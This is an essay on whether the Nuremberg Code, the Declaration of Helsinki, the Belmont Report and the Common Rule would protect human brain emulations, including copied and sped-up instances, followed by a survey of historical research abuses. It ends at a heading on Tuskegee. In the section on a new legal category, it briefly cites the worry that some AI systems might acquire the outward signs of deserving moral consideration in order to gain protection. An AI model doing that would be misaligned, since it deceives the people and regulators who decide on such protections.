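# Research ethics for emulated human subjects under the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report

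## What a brain emulation is and what the three codes require

A brain emulation is a running software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce its functions. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. If somebody does, the emulation might think and feel as the person did, and researchers would have reasons to experiment on it. The Nuremberg Code (1947), the Declaration of Helsinki (1964, last revised in 2024) and the Belmont Report (1979) shape how scientists may treat the people they study today. All three were written for patients, prisoners and volunteers with living bodies, so each protection has to be examined separately to see how far it would apply to an emulation.

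Medical testing is one reason people give for building emulations. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) mention clinicians who hope to test neurological and psychiatric treatments on emulations faster and more cheaply than in living subjects. The survey does not cover ethics, which Sandberg (2014) discusses in *Ethics of brain emulations* for both animal and human emulations. The ethical difficulty is that a model accurate enough to stand in for a patient in a drug trial may also be accurate enough to suffer as the patient would.

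### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the standard description of the project. It distinguished emulation from simulation, and the 2025 survey keeps the distinction. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make up an answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

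Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living brain, because a wiring diagram alone does not determine how each cell responds and because they will need data to check the finished model against. After death, they fix the tissue with chemicals to preserve its structure, remove the brain and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. They then image the sections with an electron microscope, in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

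Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct the errors. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers turn the map into a program by writing equations for the neurons and synapses. In the simplest version, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, while more detailed versions model the ion channels in the cell membrane. The synapses need rules for changing with use, or the model could not learn. The modellers then connect the program to a simulated or robotic body, feed it sights and sounds, and compare its behaviour with the original's.

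This procedure destroys the brain. Brain scans that are safe for living people, such as functional MRI, cannot pick out single neurons, let alone synapses, and the methods that can do so work on dead tissue. One of these is expansion microscopy, the main alternative to electron microscopy. Technicians swell the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. Preservation also has to start soon after death. Aurelia Song and colleagues found intact synapses and traceable wiring in whole pig brains when they worked within a short window, but they recovered no memory or brain activity (reported in Future Timeline, 2026). If human tissue decays as quickly, donors will have to plan the scan together with their own deaths, and none of them will be alive to answer questions about what a laboratory does with the result.

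Human emulation is still a long way off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no laboratory has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Biologists published the first wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but scientists have still not emulated its brain activity, as doctoral student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* The fruit fly is the most complex animal with a complete wiring map. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, which Tom's Hardware puts at more than 166,000 neurons. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain in the 2025 survey covers a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and the McGovern Institute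 reports an estimate that the entire mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. The largest human reconstruction also covers about one cubic millimetre, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain at similar resolution would take up at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model is an emulation. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems described a simplified model of a fly's brain connected to a simulated body, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. But only a small set of the brain's output neurons steered it, through controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies, and the company acknowledged that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.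 In reply, Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues connected a *worm's* connectome to a fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two. *The digital sphinx* (2026) reports that this combination produced highly realistic fly walking, although it had no biological meaning. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, largely conceded the point in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, saying that the company's model was not a full copy of a fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay. An ethics board, which must approve research on people before it starts, could therefore learn little about what a program is from its fluent conversation, and would have to ask how the laboratory built it.

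### Four properties that matter for research ethics

Unlike every earlier research subject, an emulation would be software, so its operators could copy it. A researcher who needed a thousand subjects would have to recruit only one. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote of backup copies, and a post on the blog Overcoming Bias quotes their expectation that the economic impact of "copyable brains" could be immense. Here, a copy means one of several separately running emulations that start from the same saved state. Copies start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ.

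They could also change its speed. An emulation's pace would depend on the computer rather than on brain chemistry, so faster hardware would mean more thinking per hour. Subjective time, the time as the emulation would experience it, equals clock time multiplied by running speed. If a technician took an hour to notice a problem at 100 times normal speed, the emulation would experience the problem for just over four days. Present machines are far from reaching that speed. Even at ordinary speed, a simplified model of a mammal's whole brain strains their memory and the links between processors.

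Operators could save the emulation's complete state and restart it from there as often as they liked. An emulation restored on Friday from Monday's saved state would remember nothing that happened after the save. Medicine has no equivalent, since a surgeon cannot return a patient to the day before an operation. It is hard to say whether a restart undoes an injury or only removes the subject who could complain of it.

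Editing may matter most to anyone developing mental enhancements. The strength of a synapse in an emulation is a number in a file, and a programmer could change that number, or ten million like it, without directly affecting other synapses, as a drug would, or damaging tissue, as surgery would. But neuroscientists cannot yet say which numbers to change to improve someone's memory, or what else would change at the same time, and the obvious way to find out is trial and error on running emulations.

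### The donor and the thousand copies

A hypothetical case combines the four properties. A donor agrees to a brain scan and signs a broad consent, which permits a general kind of future research whose details are not yet known. The scan kills the donor. A laboratory builds an emulation, saves its state, starts 1,000 copies from that state and runs them at 100 times normal speed for 30 days. The laboratory is testing a change to working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind while using them. The change may also alter personality, because the brain regions that support working memory are also involved in planning and self-control.

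For each copy, 30 days at that speed come to

30 × 100 = 3,000 days of subjective time,

or a little over eight years. The 1,000 copies together would live through about 8,200 years before the laboratory's next monthly meeting. All of this supposes that there is something it is like to be one of them, which nobody knows. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist whom the McGovern Institute interviewed, says that no existing theory of consciousness is complete enough to make any measurement of it trustworthy.

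### The Nuremberg Code

The oldest of the three codes is part of a court judgment. An American military tribunal was trying German doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners, and several of the defendants argued that no international law separated legal from illegal experiments on human beings. This worried two American doctors who were working with the prosecution, Andrew Ivy and Leo Alexander. In April 1947 Alexander gave the court a memorandum with six conditions for legitimate research, and in August, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Doctors Trial*, the judges' verdict turned them into ten. In shortened form, *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) runs as follows:

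1. The subject must consent voluntarily, with the legal capacity to do so, free from force or deceit, and with enough knowledge of the experiment to make an informed decision.
2. The experiment must promise results that benefit society and that no other method could provide.
3. Animal experiments and existing knowledge of the problem must justify it in advance.
4. The experimenters must avoid all unnecessary physical and mental suffering and injury.
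5. Nobody may conduct an experiment with prior reason to believe that it will kill or disable, except perhaps where the physicians also serve as subjects.
6. The risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.
7. Preparations and facilities must protect the subject against even a remote chance of injury, disability or death.
8. Only scientifically qualified people may conduct the experiment.
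9. The subject may end it on reaching a physical or mental state in which going on seems impossible.
10. The scientist in charge must be ready to stop it at any stage if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill.

Consent is the first and longest point of the Nuremberg Code. The judges called it "absolutely essential", made everyone who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment personally responsible for the quality of the consent, and provided no way for one person to consent for another. This is a problem for the laboratory with the thousand copies, which has only the donor's signature. Point 3 would be an obstacle sooner, because it would presumably require the laboratory to experiment on emulated animals before emulated people, and nobody has emulated even a mouse.

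The Code has less legal force than its fame suggests. The judges did not cite the ten points in their specific findings against the defendants, and no country has enacted the full list. The rule on consent did become part of treaty law in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1966, which forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without their free consent. The other points have served mainly as a model for later codes.

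### The Declaration of Helsinki

Doctors wrote the next code, the Declaration of Helsinki, for themselves. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, adopted it in 1964 and has revised it repeatedly. The 1975 revision introduced independent ethics committees, and the 2008 revision added guidance on biobanks, the stores of tissue and data that researchers keep for later studies. WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) reports that 110 partners commented on drafts of the latest version. One of the eight meetings held during that revision covered big data, machine learning and AI.

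The current Declaration of Helsinki has 37 numbered paragraphs. After the general principles, it covers risks, burdens and benefits; vulnerable people and groups; and the written protocol that every study needs. An ethics committee must approve the protocol before the study begins and has the right to monitor the work afterwards. Further parts cover privacy, consent, placebos, what researchers owe participants after a trial, the publication of results, and unproven treatments outside research. Two provisions go well beyond the Nuremberg Code. A legally authorised representative may, within limits, consent for somebody who cannot, and scientists no longer decide alone whether a study is acceptable.

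The 2024 revision also replaced "subjects" with "participants" in both the title and the text. WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024) lists this "participant-centered language" among the main changes. The change is substantive because people can be subjects of research without knowing it. "Participant" suggests that somebody asked them to take part, but nobody has asked the thousand copies. The revision also calls on everyone involved in medical research, not only physicians, to uphold the principles, which would matter in a laboratory staffed mostly by software engineers.

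The WMA cannot make law, and it describes the Declaration as a statement of high-level principles for guidance. The Declaration is binding only where a government, funder or journal requires compliance. Governments can also withdraw that requirement. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration stopped requiring foreign drug trials to follow the Declaration and adopted a separate international standard, good clinical practice.

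### The Belmont Report and the Common Rule

The Belmont Report is American and more philosophical. In July 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study, Congress created a National Commission to identify the principles that should govern research on human beings. The introduction to the report by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes monthly discussions over nearly four years. The commissioners thought that lists of rules were often inadequate for complex cases and sometimes conflicted, so *The Belmont Report* sets out three broader principles for deriving and criticising rules, each of which leads to a practice.

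Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as able to decide for themselves and to protect those who are less able to. Researchers put this principle into practice through informed consent, which the Belmont Report divides into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Subjects must learn what the study involves, understand it, and agree without threats or improper rewards. Even people with severely limited understanding should have the chance to choose as far as they can, and researchers should normally honour their objections.

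The Belmont Report defines beneficence as a duty to avoid harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. This requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits, including how likely and how severe each harm would be. Brutal or inhumane treatment of subjects is never justified, whatever the benefits. Reviewers should also consider whether a study needs human subjects at all. That requirement could push research towards emulations, because a laboratory that regarded its copies as mere software might present the thousand-copy experiment as the humane alternative to a clinical trial.

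Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. It requires researchers to select subjects fairly. The commissioners had in mind groups such as the poor hospital patients of the nineteenth century and the rural Black men of Tuskegee. Reviewers should check that researchers choose a group for reasons connected with the problem under study, not because it is easy to obtain or manipulate. Few groups would be easier to obtain than brain emulations, which could be copied as files.

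The Belmont Report also distinguishes practice, which aims only at the well-being of a particular patient, from research, which tests a hypothesis in order to produce general knowledge. An activity with any element of research should go to review. A doctor who repaired one emulation's failing memory might be practising medicine, but the laboratory with 1,000 copies is plainly doing research.

The Commission asked the department to adopt the Belmont Report whole as a statement of policy, and the report has legal force only through separate regulations. The department had already issued rules on human subjects in 1974. HHS rewrote them in 1981, taking the Commission's work into account, and in 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted the same core text, which is therefore called the Common Rule. The HHS version is subpart A of 45 CFR 46 (title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal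 Regulations), and its last major revision took effect in 2018.

The Common Rule makes Belmont's three practices conditions for approving a study. An ethics board, which the rule calls an institutional review board (IRB), may approve a study only if the investigators will seek informed consent and have minimised the risks, the remaining risks are reasonable relative to the expected benefits, and the selection of subjects is equitable. The study cannot go ahead without approval, and an institution that ignores the rule can lose its federal research money.

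The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts or supports. The Food and Drug Administration applies similar rules to trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. In most US states, a company developing an enhancement with its own money could run the thousand-copy experiment without asking an ethics board, provided it sold nothing that the agency regulates. If the company had a federal grant, whether it needed a board's approval would depend on whether the copies count as human subjects. Federal department heads have the final say on whether the rule covers a particular activity, and since the 2018 revision their decisions must be consistent with the principles of the Belmont Report.

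## Whether present rules would count an emulation as a research subject

The Common Rule defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" does either of two things. The investigator may obtain information or biospecimens (samples such as blood or tissue) through intervention or interaction with the individual and then study them, or may obtain, use, study, analyse or generate identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens. The HHS version is in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). Other agencies use the same wording, for instance in the Social Security Administration's *Definitions for purposes of this policy*.

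### The copies as candidates

The rule does not define "living", and the law has paid more attention to defining death. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most American states have enacted in some form, counts a person as dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. English courts accept the death of the brain stem as death. New Jersey exempts people whose religion rejects the brain standard, so a patient on a ventilator could be legally alive there but legally dead in Pennsylvania.

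The donor is dead by all of these standards once technicians have removed and sliced the brain. The standards don't classify a copy as dead, because it never had a heartbeat or a brain stem to lose, but that does not make it alive. Legislators wrote these tests to settle when a patient's life had ended, and they assumed the patient had a body. A lawyer for the copies might argue that the brain's functions never ceased irreversibly, since they resumed in a computer. But that argument would also imply that the donor had not died, and few courts would want to accept it because they would then have to reopen the donor's will.

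The word "individual" is a harder obstacle. Under a 2002 federal statute, "individual" in federal regulations includes every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. Because the verb is "include", the statute does not by itself exclude anyone else. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), however, a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be an inventor under the Patent Act, which requires an inventor to be an individual. The court reasoned that the word ordinarily means a human being and found nothing in the Act to suggest otherwise. The Common Rule's phrase "human subject" also suggests that the individual must be human. A laboratory monkey is a living individual in the everyday sense, and investigators intervene on it, but monkey experiments do not go to an institutional review board.

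The copies would easily meet the other elements of the definition. Intervention includes manipulating the subject or the subject's environment for research purposes, which would cover changing the strengths of synapses or altering a simulated room. Interaction includes communication, so a technician who asked a copy to repeat a string of digits would be interacting with it, and the score would be information about that copy. But meeting these elements would not make a copy a subject, because they describe only what investigators do to one. An official who gave "living individual" its ordinary meaning would most likely conclude that none of the thousand copies in the experiment was a human subject.

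### The donor, dead and alive

The Common Rule treats the donor as a human subject only until death. Researchers record the living brain before they scan it, and in the running example the scan is also a procedure on a living person, so a review board would have to approve both. Once the donor dies, the brain slices no longer come from a living individual, and the memories in the saved state are no longer private information about one. The laboratory starts the copies only after that, when the rule protects neither them nor the donor.

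Suppose instead that a future method could scan a brain without harming it, so that the donor was still alive when the laboratory ran its thousand copies. Editing a copy would not be an intervention on the donor, because it would not change the donor's body or surroundings. But the saved state would be full of private information, which the rule defines to include information that people provide for a specific purpose and reasonably expect not to be made public, such as a medical record. The laboratory would also generate such information, since a copy's behaviour under test could show how the donor would respond to a bribe or a bereavement that the donor had never faced.

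A living donor would therefore have the same protection as a person whose records are in a database. The board would have to consider whether a leak could embarrass the donor or lead to the donor losing a job, but the definition would not require it to consider whether the copies were in distress.

Researchers often take data outside the rule by removing names, since information is identifiable only if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. This would be difficult with an emulation, because the copy would know its name and could tell a technician. The laboratory might delete the copy's memories of its own life to protect the donor's privacy, but the deletion would be a further experiment on the copy.

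Even a living donor might stop counting as a research subject as the copy changes, because the information collected has to be about the donor. A copy's test scores in the first minute probably would be. After eight subjective years and a change of personality, they would mostly be about the copy. A laboratory could also combine scans from many donors. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a fictional company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers, initially setting many of her parameters to averages across their brains. Emma's abilities eventually match or exceed those of a normal adult, but research on her might have no human subject because nobody could readily trace her to one volunteer.

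Federal departments must re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years and keep a list of technologies that produce identifiable information. They could add brain scanning to the list without new legislation. That would help living donors whose emulations were based on them alone, but it would not help dead donors or the copies themselves.

The experiment might have human subjects whom nobody intended to study. A copy would remember the donor's friends and family, and if it disclosed a living sister's illness and the laboratory recorded this, the laboratory could be obtaining identifiable private information about her. Under subpart B of the HHS regulations, living people already become research subjects when researchers record information about tissue from a dead fetus in a way that identifies those people. The board could therefore have to consider the sister even though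 it would not have to consider the thousand copies.

### Human tissue, data and laboratory animals

The Declaration of Helsinki covers more than the Common Rule. It applies to medical research on human participants, "including research using identifiable human material or data", and does not require that the material or data come from living people. It would therefore cover an experiment that used the dead donor's brain slices and saved state, as research on the donor's data. The Declaration does not define "participant", so it leaves open whether the copy would also be one.

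The Human Tissue Act 2004, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, generally requires consent before anyone stores or uses a dead person's tissue for research. The tissue must consist of or include human cells, so the Act would cover a donor's brain slices but not images of those slices or an emulation.

The copies could not rely on animal law either. The US Animal Welfare Act lists dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, "live or dead", and lets the Secretary of Agriculture add other warm-blooded animals. It excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research, although rats and mice are the most common mammals in American laboratories. Congress added this exclusion in 2002, after the Department of Agriculture had settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start regulating these animals. The change was not based on any discovery about what mice can feel. A separate Public Health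 Service policy on live vertebrates gives mice in federally funded laboratories some protection, but it would not cover an emulated mouse.

### How simulation researchers describe their freedom

Neuroscientists who simulate brains already separate the person from the model in this way. Bradley and Saad complain in a footnote that researchers often use large simulations to study disease without any apparent ethical reflection. They cite a Parkinson's study that, by their account, asserts in passing that there are no limitations on virtual interventions.

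Jung, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simulated brain networks reflecting progression of Parkinson's disease* that medical guidelines permit invasive recording or surgery on a living brain only where treatment justifies it. They write that simulated networks have "no such limitations regarding virtual interventions", and mention a virtual operation to cut the fibres joining the two hemispheres. "Such" refers to the limits on surgery. The remark fairly describes what their model allowed them to do, and they did not extend it to models that might feel something.

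Their own model gives no reason to think that it could. It divided the brain into 82 or 114 regions, depending on the atlas, and the researchers tuned only two numbers for the whole network, the strength of the connections between regions and the signal delay. The simulated pattern of regions working together matched the measured one poorly, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.35. The ethical safeguards covered only the 111 people whose scans went into the model, 60 of whom had Parkinson's disease. They gave written consent, and a local ethics committee approved the study.

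This arrangement is sensible for a model this crude, but it would stay the same as the models improved. The rules set no level of detail at which a laboratory would have to return to its ethics board, so a new review would depend on someone noticing that the model had become a different kind of thing.

### Laws that deny personhood to AI

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills to deny software legal personhood in twelve American states since 2022 and attributes them mainly to religious belief, concern for child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable for harm. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's law is not really a ban, because legislators removed the prohibition and left only a general definition of "person".

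Oklahoma's House passed one of these bills by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules. Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed another bill in September, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

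Whether state laws denying personhood to artificial intelligence would cover an emulated human depends on their wording. Idaho's *Personhood Status* (2022) provides that artificial intelligence and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, the legislature and some other public bodies from granting them personhood or recognising it in them. Neither statute defines artificial intelligence. A lawyer could argue that an emulation's intelligence is natural because it was copied from a human brain, and that only the medium is artificial. In Idaho, the lawyer might add that the emulation needs no grant of personhood because the donor's personhood has continued. Utah's ban on recognition rules out that argument, and its definition of a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens* would not help the lawyer. A judge who accepted that the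 intelligence was natural could still classify the computer holding the emulation as an inanimate object. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenged the Utah law as vague and unconstitutional.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* leaves much less room for argument. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computational methods. An emulation would fit that definition, unless a court read "simulating" in the technical sense that excludes emulation. The bill would declare all such systems nonsentient for every purpose of Ohio law. It has not passed, and it will lapse when the legislative session closes at the end of 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025.

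None of these measures can change the meaning of a federal regulation, and the law can restrict experiments on beings that are not legal persons, as it does with laboratory animals. The measures would affect research indirectly. If a copy could not decide for itself, the Common Rule would require a legally authorised representative, and the choice of representative is left mainly to other law, usually state law. A Utah court could hardly appoint one for an entity that it is not allowed to recognise as having an individual's rights. In Ohio, an official who took a copy's suffering into account would be relying on something that state law had declared impossible.

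### Reading "living individual" by function

The Common Rule could cover emulations without a change to its text if "living individual" were read to include anything that perceives, remembers and responds as a person does, whatever it is made of. Ethics boards could adopt this reading without waiting for Congress, and department heads could endorse it by appealing to Belmont's principle of respect for persons.

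Courts might well reject a functional reading of "living individual", given how the judges in *Thaler* read "individual". It is also unclear which functions should count. If conversation and problem-solving are enough, ordinary chatbots qualify. If the program must reproduce the brain's internal causal processes, a board has to judge how faithful the model is, and a rough emulation could fail the test and still suffer. Before Emma can do useful work, for example, she passes through a stage in which her processing resembles dreaming or psychosis, and Bradley and Saad think she plausibly has sensations and emotions even then. A functional test would be most likely to exclude an emulation whose experiment had gone wrong. The Common Rule covers a person in a coma as fully as anybody else, and applying a functional test to everyone would put that protection at risk.

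More directly, the Common Rule lets department heads require research they support or regulate to comply with some or all of its requirements, even if the rule does not otherwise cover that research. HHS could attach this condition to every grant for human emulation without declaring any software alive. But a later secretary could withdraw the condition, and it would not apply to a company spending its own money.

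### Writing a new category

The alternative is to create a separate category for emulations, with rules suited to subjects that laboratories can copy, pause and speed up. The HHS regulations already have separate subparts for pregnant women and fetuses, for prisoners and for children. Legislatures also give beings a status for particular purposes. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the Utah code that denies personhood to AI also treats an unborn child as a human being in its homicide law. Britain extended its law on animal experiments, which covers living vertebrates, to the common octopus in 1993 and to all other cephalopods in 2012, without classifying them as vertebrates.

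Opponents of legal status for AI would object. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood depends on consciousness and that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. They add that any consciousness these networks had would be the wrong kind, partly because they operate in swarms. The point about architecture is much weaker against a model that reproduces a human brain, but the point about swarms could still apply to an emulation run as a thousand copies. Others worry that rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law could recognise some future AI systems as natural persons and still allow a reversible shutdown that preserved their state.

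A law could recognize a copy as a research subject without making it a legal person, but this would depend on how the law was drafted. Liebman describes an orthodox theory, under which anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, and a bundle theory, under which personhood arises from a cluster of them. Under the orthodox theory, a state law giving a copy even one right, such as a right to refuse a test, would make it a person and conflict with Utah's statute. Legislators could avoid this by placing duties on the laboratory instead, as animal-welfare laws do, but the copy could not then go to court itself and would have to rely on an inspector.

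The strongest objection to a new category is that its boundary could become another mouse exclusion. If the category covered only models of one particular person's brain, laboratories could avoid it by combining scans from two donors. If it depended on behaviour, they could train the emulation not to show that behaviour. Bradley and Saad favour legal protection for AI systems that merit moral consideration, but warn that other systems might acquire the outward signs of meriting it in order to gain protection. Defining the category as any program whose structure comes from scans of human brains would solve most of these problems, because a composite like Emma would still qualify and a chatbot could not acquire that origin. But the definition would also include Jung and colleagues' two-number model, so it would need a minimum level of detail, and nobody yet knows where to set that minimum.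 The category should therefore have a fixed date for revision, as the Common Rule does for identifiability. The Regulatory Review criticises the personhood laws for lacking one.

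## Research abuses that relied on treating people as lesser or as non-persons

Doctors and governments have excluded people from protection for reasons as poor as those for excluding laboratory mice. The victims in six cases between the 1840s and the 1970s ranged in legal status from enslaved women, whom the law treated as property, to free adult citizens.

### Enslaved women in Alabama

Between 1845 and 1849 the surgeon J. Marion Sims operated on about a dozen enslaved women in Montgomery, Alabama. Long, obstructed labours had left holes between the bladder and the vagina, so the women leaked urine constantly. Sims named only three of them, Anarcha, Betsey and Lucy. He operated on Anarcha about 30 times before his silver wire stitches held. He used no anaesthetic, although surgeons in Boston demonstrated ether in 1846.

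The women had no legal power to refuse, and Sims made his arrangements with their owners. According to his autobiography, he offered to keep Anarcha and Betsey at his own expense if their owners paid for their clothes and the taxes on them. He also wrote that the women were eager for the surgery. They may have been, since the condition was miserable and nobody else could cure it, but none of them left her own account, and a woman who was not free to leave could hardly have refused a thirtieth operation. Sims later opened a women's hospital in New York and became one of the best-known surgeons of the century. New York City removed his statue from Central Park in 2018.

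### The Nazi camps and the Doctors' Trial

The German government took away its victims' legal protection in stages. From 1933 the police could send people to concentration camps without charging them or bringing them before a court, and in 1935 the Nuremberg Laws deprived Jews of full citizenship. The judgment in the Doctors' Trial, in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 1*, describes the victims as prisoners of war and civilians, including Jews and "asocial persons", imprisoned "without so much as a semblance of trial". No subject in the record had consented or was free to withdraw.

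Much of the research in Nazi concentration camps was for the armed forces. At Dachau, doctors put prisoners in a low-pressure chamber that reproduced conditions at altitudes of up to 68,000 feet, and kept others in tanks of ice water for up to three hours. To test the drug sulfanilamide at Ravensbrück, doctors cut prisoners' legs, infected the wounds and forced in wood shavings and ground glass. At Buchenwald, they infected healthy prisoners with typhus only to keep the germ alive for later experiments, and more than 90 percent of those prisoners died.

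Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues (2016), in *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*, matched names across camp records, court files and compensation claims. They confirmed 15,754 victims and listed another 12,005 people whose claims they could not yet confirm. Of the confirmed victims, 383 died during the procedures, and 781 died or were killed afterwards, some of them killed because the perpetrators feared their testimony. Researchers used the bodies of another 2,956, many of them executed prisoners or murdered psychiatric patients. Most victims survived, often with lasting injuries. Poles were the largest national group, and victims were most often in their early twenties. Researchers subjected one Polish priest, Leon Michałowski, to a malaria experiment in August 1942 and a freezing experiment that October.

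The murdered patients came from the so-called euthanasia programme, which killed at least 230,000 people with disabilities, according to *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023). According to the indictment, these people were regarded as "useless eaters", and their relatives received false reports that they had died naturally. *Historical review*, a short history of German neurology, records that Julius Hallervorden, a brain researcher in Berlin, examined about 700 of the patients' brains. Leo Alexander, who later advised the prosecution at Nuremberg, interviewed Hallervorden in 1945 and reported him as saying that it was none of his business where the brains came from.

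The trial ended in August 1947 with 16 of the 23 defendants convicted. Seven of them were hanged on 2 June 1948, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Ravindra Ghooi's critique, *The Nuremberg Code*, recounts the opening statement of the chief prosecutor, Telford Taylor, who said that the defendants had treated people with less humanity than Nazi law required for animals. That law, passed in November 1933, required scientists to use animals sparingly and kill them painlessly.

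### Unit 731

Japan's army began human experiments in occupied north-eastern China in the autumn of 1933, under the military doctor Ishii Shiro, and formally established Unit 731 in 1936 to develop biological weapons. The victims were mostly Chinese, with some Soviet citizens and others. The military police handed over many of them without trial as suspected spies or resistance members. Researchers infected victims with plague, cholera and other diseases and dissected some of them alive.

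Staff called these prisoners *maruta*, or logs. TheCollector's *Unit 731* traces the word to a cover story in which local people who asked about the large new buildings were told the place was a lumber mill. This story may be embellished, but New World Encyclopedia's *Unit 731* also describes "logs" as an internal term for the victims.

Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, counts 850 dead by July 1943, based on an American report and a list of specimens that one of the unit's pathologists took to Japan. Specialists widely accept a total of about 3,000 by 1945. Tsuneishi also argues that the staff knew the experiments were inhumane, and that this was why the army thought it needed secret units. The first doctors worked under false names. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports on newly released records of a branch unit that recruited staff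 under the names of ordinary infantry units. A former medic testified that the branch set fire to all its buildings as it retreated.

A Soviet court at Khabarovsk tried twelve captured men in December 1949 and sentenced them to between two and 25 years. By 1956 all had gone home except one, who killed himself just before he was due to return. None of the unit's members who reached Japan in 1945 stood trial for war crimes. The United States gave them immunity in exchange for their results, while its own tribunal was trying German doctors for similar acts.

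### Guatemala and Willowbrook

In the other three cases the victims had never formally lost their legal rights. Between 1946 and 1948, US Public Health Service doctors led by John Cutler exposed people in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid to study how to prevent and treat these infections. *Presidential Commission found gross violations in Guatemalan studies* (2015) gives the number exposed as 1,308. They were mainly soldiers, prisoners and psychiatric patients. The researchers infected some through sex workers they supplied and others by direct inoculation. Urdaneta (2011) reports that fewer than 700 received any documented treatment. Yee, in *Bioethics commission rules Guatemalan STD research unethical*, reports that the commission found evidence of 83 deaths but could not establish how many were due to the experiments.

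One psychiatric patient, Berta, was infected with syphilis early in 1948. In August, Cutler noted that she seemed about to die. The same day, he put gonorrhoeal pus in her eyes and infected her with syphilis again. She died within days.

Cutler's group had given American prisoners the chance to consent to a similar study in 1943, as WYSO's *Commission* (2011) recounts, so they knew how to ask permission. In *Ethically Impossible* (2011), the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues therefore judged the doctors by their own understanding of medical ethics at the time and still found gross violations. The doctors stopped the infection experiments in 1948 and never published them. Decades later, the historian Susan Reverby came across Cutler's papers in a university archive, and President Obama apologised to Guatemala's president in October 2010.

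From 1956 until the early 1970s, the paediatrician Saul Krugman and his colleagues deliberately infected newly admitted children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a crowded state institution on Staten Island for children with intellectual disabilities. At first they fed the children virus from the faeces of infected residents. More than 700 children passed through the research unit. The researchers worked openly, with signed consent forms from parents and approval from several official bodies, and published their results in leading journals.

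Krugman argued that nearly all the children would have caught hepatitis within months of arriving, and that his clean, well-staffed ward protected them from other diseases. But hepatitis was common there because New York State had packed the children together. Parents also had less choice than it seemed, because in 1964 the institution closed its ordinary wards to new admissions, and for a time families could get a place only in the hepatitis unit. The research helped to distinguish hepatitis A from hepatitis B and contributed to a vaccine. Public criticism grew after the anaesthetist Henry Beecher included Willowbrook in a 1966 list of unethical studies. The work ended a few years later, and no one was prosecuted.

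### Tuskegee

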